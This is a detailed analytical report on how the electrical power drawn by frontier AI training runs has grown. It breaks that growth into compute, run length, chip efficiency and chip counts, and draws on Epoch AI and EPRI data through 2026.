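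The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s that Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Coverage also varies among large buyers of H100s, from 43 percent of Meta's to none of Apple's. For about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, the dataset includes a machine that was plausibly used, with official confirmation for a third. Each entry is a single campus, so the dataset also misses the combined size of runs that Google and others have spread over several sites.

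The second series is also not fully independent of the first. Several of the researchers work at Epoch AI, and they used its database of models as one of their sources. They estimated 85 percent of the power figures from chip counts, with much the same formula. The agreement between the two series is therefore good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on which models are in the database, but weaker evidence that the formula is right.

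A better test of the formula is to compare its results with the power figures that owners report for the same machines. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. Epoch AI's later comparison also checked whether the formula has a bias that depends on machine size, which would distort a trend because newer machines are larger. Calculated power rose almost exactly in proportion to reported power, with an exponent of 1.009, where 1 would mean no such bias. The owners' figures are inconsistent, though, because some cover only IT power and others cover the whole facility.

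Coverage has improved since then. Epoch AI estimates that its separate data centre tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, by September 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that the record IT power capacity at one data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. It found that the record computing capacity at one site had grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. These figures measure sites, which may run many jobs at once, but they show no sign that the hardware available for training has stopped growing.

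### Missing models

Epoch AI's data includes power figures for only six of the 25 largest training runs that Pilz and colleagues list as of March 2025: Grok 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Inflection AI's Inflection-2. The runs without figures include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The data has no figures for any Anthropic model or for any OpenAI model after GPT-4.

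Selective disclosure could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction. Companies that keep their hardware secret may have trained models with more power than the public data suggests, in which case true growth has been faster. But a company with an exceptionally large cluster has good reason to advertise it, as xAI did with Colossus. The recent data would then include too many exceptional runs and overstate growth for the typical frontier model.

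EPRI thinks it unlikely that any model released by August 2025 took substantially more power to train than Grok 3 or Grok 4. If so, the data up to then are not missing a much larger run, though secrecy may have affected the data on the other large runs.

That judgement can't be extended to 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a public chart of the highest figure in Epoch AI's database, still showed a maximum of just over 100 MW in August 2026. The maximum has probably stayed there because developers have disclosed too little about their newer runs for anyone to estimate their power. Taken literally, it would lower growth since GPT-3 to about 1.7x a year, but Ostrovsky, in July 2026, still describes the power required to train a frontier model as roughly doubling every year.

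### Wrong chip counts and late dates

Errors in individual chip counts add scatter. They greatly affect a growth rate calculated from two runs, but have much less effect on one fitted to dozens. For example, removing the faulty Megatron-LM entry leaves the growth rate for the 61 models at 2.1x.

A bias that changes over time would be more serious, because adding models doesn't average it away. Suppose estimates for recent runs understate power by a factor of 1.4 relative to estimates for the earliest runs, which is about the largest disagreement between Epoch AI's own sets of overheads. Correcting that would raise the growth rate over 14 years only from 2.1x to 2.15x a year. Correcting the same error between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which are less than two years apart, would raise the rate from 2.5x to about 3.0x a year. Errors of this kind therefore affect claims about a recent acceleration or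 slowdown much more than they affect the long-run trend.

Dating runs by model release introduces a different error. A run draws its power months before the model's release, and developers rarely disclose when training began. Grok 3, for example, came out 24 weeks after its cluster started up. EPRI notes that its data therefore lags current runs by at least several months.

A constant lag shifts the whole line without changing its slope. If the lag has grown because runs last longer, the fit slightly understates growth. For example, if the lag were six months longer in 2025 than in 2011, dating runs by when they started would give power growth of nearly 2.2x a year instead of 2.1x.

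The lag matters more for estimates of how much power the largest run draws at a given moment. At growth of 2.1x a year, a six-month delay means that the largest run under way draws about 45 percent more power than the largest one behind a released model. A utility that plans from released models would be using figures that were out of date when they appeared.

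## How the growth divides between more chips, longer runs and better efficiency

The training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of four or five a year, while the power used by their training runs has a little more than doubled each year. Longer runs and more efficient hardware account for the difference.

### From definitions to growth rates

A run's energy is its training compute divided by the number of operations it gets from each joule. Dividing that energy by the run's duration gives its average power:

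power = training compute ÷ (duration × achieved FLOP per joule)

Achieved FLOP per joule depends on the chips' theoretical efficiency, their utilisation, and the overheads of servers and cooling. The same relation holds for yearly growth factors:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

The result also applies to peak power if the ratio of peak to average stays the same.

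In an example from EPRI, compute grows by 4x a year, the duration of runs by 1.26x and the energy efficiency of chips by 1.4x. Power therefore grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year. The example leaves out changes in utilisation and overheads.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to measure each one's share of the growth. Growth of 4x in compute is two doublings. In EPRI's example, more power accounts for 1.18 of those doublings, better efficiency for 0.49 and longer runs for 0.33. So about 59 percent of the growth comes from more power, 24 percent from efficiency and 17 percent from longer runs.

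The same calculation works for two real runs, GPT-4 and Grok 3. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation. EPRI lists GPT-4 at 22 MW for roughly 95 days and Grok 3 at 150 MW for roughly 120 days. Power therefore rose 6.8-fold and duration 1.26-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.9 for efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, power accounts for 68 percent of the increase, efficiency for 24 percent and duration for 8 percent. With the lower power figures in Epoch AI's database, power's share falls to 62 percent and efficiency's rises to 29 percent. Both calculations rely on secondhand reports about GPT-4.

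### How fast training compute has grown

The growth rate of compute depends on which models count and when the trend starts. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated it for several groups.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 by training compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10 by training compute | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
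| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Growth in the top 10 slowed around 2018. Epoch AI thinks one plausible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters that took longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this.

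The growth rate since 2018 also depends on whether the trend includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. They used far more computation than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI left them out. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2x to 3.3x, because the trend then starts from a higher point.

A simpler check is to project forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model at 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and growth of 5x would put it at 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, the projections are 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5 × 10^25. The check still works for later models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of 4.2x a year since GPT-3.

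### Two accounts of the same gap

Epoch AI gives another breakdown, covering ten years. Hardware became 12 times as efficient, switching to shorter number formats improved efficiency by another factor of 8, and runs became 4 times as long. Together these reduced the power needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of 384, or 1.8x a year. The table compares this with EPRI's example, with compute growing 4x a year in both.

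| Factor | EPRI's example, per year | Share of compute growth | Ten-year account, total | Per year | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.26x | 17% | 4x | 1.15x | 10% |
| More efficient hardware | 1.4x | 24% | 12x | 1.28x | 18% |
| Shorter number formats | Not included | – | 8x | 1.23x | 15% |
| More power | 2.27x | 59% | about 2,700x | 2.2x | 57% |

The two accounts differ on efficiency partly because they treat number formats differently. Switching to a shorter format gives a one-time jump in efficiency, and the ten-year account goes back far enough to include the move from 32-bit to 16-bit training. EPRI's 1.4x figure comes from nine widely used chips released since 2019. EPRI counts a possible switch to 8-bit training separately, as a future gain.

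The difference in duration is harder to explain. Growth of 1.26x a year would make runs ten times as long after ten years, rather than four times. Epoch AI doesn't say how it arrived at the factor of 4.

EPRI's factors for duration and efficiency multiply to 1.76x a year, and the ten-year account's multiply to 1.81x. The totals are close because the ten-year account has a higher figure for efficiency and a lower one for duration. The measured trends also limit how far apart the totals can be. If compute grew by 4x a year and power by 2.1x, duration and efficiency together must have contributed about 1.9x, however that growth is split between them.

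### Mismatched samples

EPRI's example combines the growth in compute for frontier models since 2018 with the growth in training time for all notable models since 2010, but training time has grown faster for frontier models than for notable models as a whole.

| Models | Growth in duration per year |
|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010, as EPRI gives it | 1.26x |
| Notable models since 2010, without fine-tuned ones (Epoch AI) | 1.2x |
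| Top 5 language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 1.4x |
| Top 10 models since 2018 (Epoch AI) | 1.5x |

The last figure best matches the compute trend because it covers the same kind of model over the same period. If compute grows 4.2x a year, duration 1.5x and efficiency 1.4x, then power grows 2.0x a year. Longer runs then account for 28 percent of compute growth instead of 17 percent, and the share from added power drops to 48 percent.

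Other estimates have the same problem. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of a training run, counting electricity and hardware depreciation during the run, grew by 2.4x a year. Electricity is a small part of that cost, so dividing 2.4x by the 1.2x growth in run duration should roughly give the growth in the hardware's purchase price, 2.0x. Their direct estimate was 2.5x, and they attribute the difference to the different models in each calculation. They also estimated from chip counts and server ratings that power capacity grew by 2.2x a year, with an interval of 1.9x to 2.6x.

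Better utilisation could also slow the growth in power. Epoch AI found that utilisation improved by about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with data, though that is too few models to be confident in the trend. Including this improvement in EPRI's example would lower power growth from 2.27x to 2.06x.

### Testing the relation with faster compute growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for the top 5 language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. An earlier summary gave the same rate, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Combined with EPRI's figures for duration and efficiency, 5x implies that power grows 2.8x a year. The interval for compute gives a range of 2.3x to 3.4x for power, not counting uncertainty in duration or efficiency.

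Growth of 2.8x a year would multiply power by about 180 over five years, compared with about 41 at the measured 2.1x. But the 2.1x is an average since 2011, while the 5x starts in 2020, so a fairer comparison would fit the compute and power trends to the same models over the same years. This is possible with the 61 frontier models in Epoch AI's power data, which all have figures for both.

| Models released from | Number of models | Compute growth per year | Power growth per year | Left for duration and efficiency |
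|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 61 | 4.8x | 2.1x | 2.2x |
| 2018 | 48 | 5.1x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 2020 | 30 | 5.0x | 2.7x | 1.9x |

From 2020 onwards, compute in these models grew by 5.0x a year and power by 2.7x. The relation predicted power growth of 2.8x, well within the interval of 2.2x to 3.3x for the measured rate. With the 1.4x duration growth of frontier language models, which suits this period better, it predicts 2.6x, also close to the measured rate. The 5x estimate is therefore consistent with the power data, and both suggest that power has grown faster since 2020 than its long-run average.

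The table also shows that EPRI's 2.27x came close to the measured 2.1x partly by luck. EPRI used a compute trend that starts in 2018, when power in this sample was growing by about 2.5x a year. Over the full period, duration and efficiency contributed 2.2x a year, more than in either account. Their contribution was smaller in later years, as expected if much of the gain from shorter number formats came early, but the samples are small and the decline could be chance.

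In these fits, more power accounts for 48 to 62 percent of compute growth, depending on the starting year. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than between half and three fifths.

### More chips or more power per chip

Power can also be split into the number of chips and the power each one uses. Epoch AI attributes the growth in power to the increase in the number of chips and says that power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year.

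Since 2011, more chips have accounted for 90 percent of the growth in power, measured on a logarithmic scale. The database lists an image-recognition network from that year at 1.9 kW, equivalent to about four chips at the 480 watts typical of single-chip runs in the following years. It lists Grok 3 at 110 MW, equivalent to about 80,000 chips at 1,376 watts each. The number of chips therefore rose about 20,000-fold, while the power per chip roughly tripled, growing by about 8 percent a year.

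Since 2019, power per chip has mattered more. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers grew by 1.6x a year and the power of those systems by 2.0x, which implies that power per chip grew by about 25 percent a year.

In their data, computing performance per chip grew by 1.6x a year and energy efficiency by 1.34x. Since power is performance divided by efficiency, power per chip rose by about 19 percent a year.

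The two machines at either end of the data give a similar result. Summit had 27,648 chips and needed 13 MW, or 470 watts per chip. Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. Power per chip therefore grew by 21 percent a year, although Summit's figure may not cover the same overheads as Colossus's.

On these figures, roughly two thirds of the growth in power since 2019 came from more chips and one third from more power per chip.

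The gap between "a few percent" and about 20 percent comes mostly from different estimates of chip performance. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts: 1.69x a year from more chips, 1.41x from faster chips and 1.53x from longer runs. If chips became 1.41 times as fast and 1.4 times as efficient each year, the power each chip used barely changed. However, the estimate for chip speed rises to 1.6x a year, the same as the rate for supercomputers, when the data start in 2017.

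The higher figure for power per chip fits the other evidence better. If the number of chips had grown by 1.69x a year and power per chip by 3 percent, total power would have grown by only about 1.74x a year, but the measured rates for training runs and supercomputers since 2018 or 2019 are between 1.9x and 2.5x.

### Rubin and the chip count

The rated power of Nvidia's chips has risen further with each recent generation. The H100, which began shipping in late 2022, is rated at 700 watts. Its successor, the B200, followed two years later at 1,000 watts, and the version in Meta's GB200 servers can draw up to 1,200 watts.

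Rubin, the newest generation, is rated well above that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a figure of 2,300 watts, from an unofficial source, up from the 1,800 that Nvidia originally announced. Hashrate Index lists both as settings of the same chip, 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 for maximum performance.

Nvidia's documentation supports a figure in this range. It rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW at the highest setting. Each rack has 72 GPUs, so the rack needs about 3,150 watts per GPU, including ordinary processors and other equipment. The corresponding figure for an H100 server is 1,275 watts.

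From the H100 to Rubin, rated power per chip rose by between 27 and 35 percent a year, depending on the setting, so "a few percent a year" no longer describes the hardware developers are installing. If the total power of the largest runs kept growing by 2.1x a year over the same four years, the chips' higher ratings would account for a third to two fifths of that growth.

The number of chips in a large run could fall while its power stays the same. A 100 MW supply for servers can run about 78,000 H100s but only about 32,000 Rubin GPUs at full rating. Nvidia says Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, the previous generation, which includes the B200. On that basis, a developer who replaced 100,000 GB200 chips at 1,200 watts with 25,000 Rubin chips at 2,300 watts would cut the chips' combined rating from 120 MW to about 58 MW. Nvidia's claim probably reflects favourable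 conditions, and a developer might well use the spare power for more chips.

The split between "more chips" and "more power per chip" also depends on what counts as a chip, although the total power of a run does not. An H100 has one large piece of processor silicon, called a die, while Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two. Nvidia once planned to count the dies separately, which is why the Tom's Hardware article calls the Rubin rack "NVL144" and Nvidia now calls it "NVL72". Rated power per die fell from 700 watts in the H100 to 500 in the B200, then rose to between 900 and 1,150 in Rubin.

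This is mainly a problem for power forecasts based on chip counts. Multiplying a future chip count by the 1,500 watts that EPRI gives for an H100 would greatly underestimate the power used by a site full of Rubin GPUs.

### What happens if one factor changes

The growth relation follows from the definitions of power, energy and efficiency, so it holds for any set of runs. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if one of the factors changed.

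If runs stop getting longer, power growth depends on whether developers still increase compute by 4x a year. In EPRI's example, doing so would require clusters to grow faster, and power would grow by 2.86x a year, or about 190-fold over five years. If developers kept to the original rate of cluster growth, power would still grow by 2.27x a year, or about 60-fold over five years, and compute growth would slow to 3.2x a year.

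EPRI makes the same point about its own model. A run's compute depends partly on its duration, so developers could respond to a limit on duration in either way. More efficient chips could likewise reduce a run's power or lead developers to train larger models.

Forecasting with this relation requires choosing which factor stays on its trend. EPRI's main forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at a steady rate, because that rate has been stable through many changes in the industry. EPRI also suggests that growth is steady because larger runs need more training data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare even if better chips suddenly become available.

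Compute growth has been less steady than this suggests. EPRI puts it at 6.7x a year in the top 10 before 2018 and 4.2x afterwards. Compute may also be the result of other limits. If money or electricity determines how large a cluster a developer can build, compute will follow from the size of the cluster, the efficiency of its chips and the length of the run, and a forecast should start from the growth of budgets or power supplies.

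## Energy efficiency per computation and whether it saves power

An H100 running at its theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Newer chips use less, so they can train the same model with less power. Whether they reduce the power used by the largest runs depends on what developers do with the saving.

### How a chip does more with each joule

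A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, and most of its energy goes into charging the transistors and the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give the energy a wire uses each time it charges and discharges as:

energy = capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge a wire holds per volt, and it grows with the wire's length. Designers can therefore save energy with shorter wires, a lower voltage or fewer switches per operation.

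Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, which take less energy to charge. Until about 2000, each new generation also ran at a lower voltage, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. This ended largely because transistors at very low voltages leak current when they should be off. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would roughly halve the energy needed to charge a wire.

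Moving data costs far more than arithmetic, as these rough values from Ho and colleagues show.

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from memory | about 5 picojoules |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 picojoules |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of calculating with it, so a chip can be efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, allows this. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations on two million numbers, or a thousand operations for each number fetched.

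AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. They pass numbers directly between neighbouring arithmetic units, and many units share control circuitry. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores made chips ten times as fast. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the tensor cores probably account for the other factor of five.

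Simpler circuits may offer further gains. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do in one clock cycle, while Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip is used for 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multiplications require.

### How fast efficiency has improved

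The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, whom the long-run trend is named after, reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the efficiency of computers at full output doubled every 1.6 years from the start of the computer age until 2000, and every 2.6 years after that. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. In an article for Electronic Design, he and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD write that efficiency improved roughly 100-fold per decade before 2000 and 16-fold per decade afterwards.

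| Sample | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | Mid-1940s to 2000 | about 55% | 1.6 years |
| Computers in general | After 2000 | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| 47 AI chips | 2010 to 2023 | 26% (23% to 29%) | 3.0 years |
| Nine leading AI chips | Since 2019 | 40% (30% to 60%) | 2.1 years |

Laptops have improved faster than the second row indicates, because designers have cut the energy laptops use when idle. These savings don't help a training run, which keeps its chips busy for months.

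Over five years, the lower estimate for AI chips, 26 percent a year, would make them 3.2 times as efficient, and the higher estimate, 40 percent a year, would make them 5.4 times as efficient. EPRI considers the lower rate more statistically robust because it comes from a larger sample, but thinks the higher rate may better represent the chips that frontier developers buy. Pilz and colleagues found a rate between the two, 34 percent a year, for leading AI supercomputers.

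Different number formats may explain part of the gap. Ho and colleagues say the older study's GPU trend is for 32-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares chips on the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that recent models use. Chip designers have had more reason to improve 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. Epoch AI found the same doubling time for general-purpose GPUs in 2023, so the overview may have combined two different trends.

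### Recent chip generations

Nvidia's B200 can do 127 percent more 16-bit operations per second than the H100, and its rated power is about 42 percent higher, so it is about 60 percent more efficient. The chips came out two years apart, which makes the improvement roughly 27 percent a year, close to the lower trend. Over the four years from the A100, the H100's predecessor, to the B200, efficiency about tripled, or rose 32 percent a year.

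Nvidia has also advertised the B200 as 25 times as efficient as the H100, but that figure applies to particular inference tasks. EPRI compares theoretical speeds instead, because developers already optimise large training runs heavily.

Google's chips have recently improved faster. Its sixth-generation TPU is 67 percent more efficient than the TPU v5e, which became available just over a year earlier. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's 2024 comparison was Meta's own MTIA, at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, about 50 percent more than the H100. Meta still filled its 83,000-chip site with Nvidia GB200s, so efficiency evidently isn't the only thing that matters to developers.

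For Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, the available figures allow only a rough estimate. If one Rubin GPU does the training work of four Blackwell GPUs, as Nvidia says, and draws 2,300 watts, it is 1.7 to 2.1 times as efficient as Blackwell, depending on whether the Blackwell chip draws 1,000 or 1,200 watts. Over two years, efficiency would have improved by 32 to 44 percent a year. Some of that gain may come from a shorter number format rather than better hardware.

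### Shorter number formats

A FLOP counts as one operation regardless of its number format. Comparing a new chip's 8-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed therefore combines the gain from better hardware with the gain from lower precision, and only the hardware gain can continue for long.

The simplest way to multiply two 4-bit numbers is to pair every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 16 small circuits. Two 8-bit numbers take 64, and two 16-bit numbers take 256. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of the multiplication to about a quarter, but it only halves the energy of moving the numbers, because there are half as many bits to move. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that, in practice, each halving about doubles a chip's speed. If the chip's power stays the same, FLOP per joule also doubles.

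A real training run may gain less. EPRI warns that the model may learn less well from less precise numbers, and that utilisation may fall. Developers also tend to keep the most sensitive calculations in a more precise format. If the operations that use three quarters of the energy become twice as efficient and the rest do not change, the whole run becomes only 1.6 times as efficient.

According to EPRI, most recent models as of August 2025 were still trained in 16-bit formats. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia had used an 8-bit format for Nemotron-H. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and Nemotron-H took 6.7 × 10^24, or 1 and 2 percent of the computation for Grok 3. 8-bit training has therefore worked at about the scale of the largest runs of 2022.

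Researchers had proposed methods for 4-bit training by 2023, and by November 2026 Epoch AI listed both 8-bit and 4-bit numbers among the common formats for AI. That description covers inference as well as training, so it doesn't show how far the largest training runs have moved to 4 bits. Inference can generally use less precise numbers than training, which has to make millions of tiny corrections to the weights.

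The gains from lower-precision number formats will soon run out. An 8-bit format can represent 256 different values, a 4-bit format 16, and a 2-bit format only four. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the formats now in use. A developer still training in 16-bit could double its efficiency by switching to 8-bit arithmetic and perhaps double it again with 4-bit. That would equal two to four years of chip improvement at 40 percent a year. One doubling spread over five years would add about 15 percent a year to the growth in efficiency during that period and nothing afterward.

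### Gains outside the chip

Better cooling, leaner servers and higher utilisation also save energy, but each has a ceiling.

| Factor | Typical value | Ideal value | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1 | 1.1x to 1.3x |
| Server power relative to its AI chips | about 2 | 1 | 2x |
| Utilisation | 30 to 40 percent | 100 percent | 2.5x to 3.3x |

Data centres have already made most of the possible improvement in PUE. The industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and large AI sites are below that. If Google used no energy for cooling and had no electrical losses, its consumption would fall by only about 9 percent.

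Servers have more room to improve. EPRI is unsure whether their overhead will fall, but figures for Nvidia's recent systems suggest that it has been falling. An H100 server draws 1.82 times the rated power of its GPUs, and a GB200 server draws 1.53 times. The ratio is about 1.37 for a 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack, if its 72 GPUs take 2,300 watts each. Some of the drop may come from moving cooling equipment out of the server and into the building, where it counts towards PUE. The overhead can't fall to zero, because the GPUs need memory, networking and ordinary processors to work.

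Higher utilisation would let fewer chips do the same work in the same time. EPRI finds no clear trend in utilisation, because larger clusters, where chips spend more time waiting for one another, offset the gains from better software. Memory also limits utilisation. Epoch AI found that chips' speed doubled every 2.3 years while the rate at which they can read from memory doubled only every four years, so keeping the arithmetic units supplied with data has become harder.

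If a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and 40 percent utilisation reached all three ideals, the power for a given computation would fall to a sixth. That reduction equals about five years of chip improvement at 40 percent a year, but no real data centre could come close to it.

### The physical limit

Nearly all processors use CMOS technology, and physics limits how efficient it can become. Erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A practical transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that much energy to store a bit reliably.

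For their estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that an ideal processor would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation and charge at least one wire per switch. They sampled at random from plausible ranges for the energy per switch, the length and capacitance of the wires, and the voltage. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided this by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

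Ho and colleagues put the limit at a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. That range covers roughly one standard deviation either way, so there is about a one in three chance that the true limit lies outside it. EPRI calculates that reaching the low end would take 10 years if efficiency improves by 50 percent a year, and 15 years at 30 percent. Improvement could slow well before then, as it did after 2000.

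Sandia's *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a presentation from a US national laboratory, gives a much less optimistic estimate. It puts individual conventional CMOS devices only about 10 times away from their ultimate limit, with practical limits closer still. At 40 percent a year, a ten-fold improvement from 2023 would take about seven years, so on this estimate the limit could matter by 2030. But this estimate covers only the energy of the basic devices. Designers could still reduce the number of switches per operation and the distance data travels, and the H100's large transistor overhead suggests they have room to do so.

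Both estimates assume that a chip turns the energy stored in its transistors into heat. Reversible computing would recover much of that energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that chips approaching Landauer's limit could be about a million times as efficient as today's, and that reversible designs could be even more efficient. Either improvement would require a very different kind of chip.

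### Lower power or larger models

More efficient chips save power when the amount of training is fixed. EPRI estimates that Grok 3's training run drew roughly 150 MW, and B200s doing the same work in the same time would need about 94 MW.

The objection is that a developer with B200s will train a larger model. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it can be partial, complete or more than complete. Suppose chips become *g* times as efficient and developers respond by increasing training compute by a factor of *g* to the power *r*. If the length of the run stays the same, its power then changes by:

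change in power = g^(r − 1)

With a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency and no response (*r* = 0), power falls by 37 percent. If *r* is 0.5, it falls by 21 percent. If *r* is 1, developers use the entire gain for more computation and power stays the same. If *r* is 1.5, power rises by 26 percent.

More efficient chips save developers little on electricity compared with what the chips cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity, compared with $30,000 for the chip. A 1.6-fold improvement in efficiency would save about $1,100, less than 4 percent of the chip's price. Including servers and cooling would raise the saving, but electricity would still be a small part of the total cost. Developers mainly want more computation for their money, and they spend what they can on chips.

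New chips also deliver more computation per dollar. EPRI puts that improvement at about 30 percent a year, close to the 40 percent it gives for computation per watt. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws roughly as much power as before, and a developer that doubles its hardware budget will install about twice as many megawatts. If budgets determine the size of a run, more efficient chips do little to lower its power.

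More efficient chips could slow the growth in power use if, as EPRI suggests, the pace of compute growth depends on how fast developers can prepare data and experiments. In that case, developers couldn't immediately use all the extra computation the chips offer.

Epoch AI's data on the 61 frontier models offer some support for this second view. The models' training compute grew at about the same rate whichever starting year is used, while their power grew faster in the later years, when efficiency and longer runs contributed less. This is consistent with developers keeping to a compute target. If power or budgets had been the constraint, compute growth should have slowed. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

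### What happened after DeepSeek-V3

A sudden improvement in efficiency is a better test of whether efficiency saves power than a gradual one, and DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to providing one. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. Its training run drew about 3 MW, compared with 22 MW for Meta's. Most of the saving came from needing fewer operations rather than less energy per operation, but the effect on power is the same.

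American companies increased their investment plans despite such savings, which suggests that the savings did not reduce demand. The four largest spenders, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, planned more than $320 billion of capital investment for 2025, up about 40 percent from 2024, with most of it going to AI. EPRI notes that every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, in January 2025. That April, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training drew an estimated 43 MW, twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

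The timing weakens this evidence. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion plan in early January, before R1 came out, and Meta had probably begun training Behemoth by then too. Companies also invest to serve users, so their budgets don't show how large they intended their training runs to be. And DeepSeek may have had little choice about the size of its run, because US export controls limit Chinese access to leading chips.

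Later data are stronger evidence that efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. With chips' energy efficiency improving by 40 percent a year, the power needed to run each quarter's new chips would still have grown by about 1.8x a year. The industry's demand for chips and electricity kept growing after DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024.

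General progress in training methods hasn't reduced the power used by the largest runs either. EPRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Combined with chips whose energy efficiency improves by a third each year, this would let a developer match last year's model with a quarter of the power. But the power used by the largest runs has doubled each year because developers have aimed for better models instead.

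None of this shows how much power the largest runs would have drawn without the improvements. With less efficient chips, developers might have built bigger power supplies or settled for smaller models. Upgrades at existing sites would be better evidence, particularly if developers published their power use and training compute before and after. If Nvidia's claim is right, a site that replaced its GB200s with Rubin chips could do the same work with about half the power, or about twice the work with the same power. Meta made the second choice on a smaller scale when it lowered the power limit on each GB200 and used the power this freed for more chips.

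## The largest runs and the gigawatt data centres of 2025 and 2026

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, and Grok 3, at 110 MW, is still the largest with a power figure in Epoch AI's database. xAI released both in the first seven months of 2025. Data centres have since grown much larger. The original Colossus site in Memphis opened in September 2024 with 139 MW of IT power, and its successor, Colossus 2, had about 1,246 MW by late November 2026. Training runs have almost certainly grown too, but developers have not published figures that show by how much.

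### What developers have disclosed since Grok 4

Neither the developers nor Epoch AI has published compute or power figures for the 2026 generation of models, which includes OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

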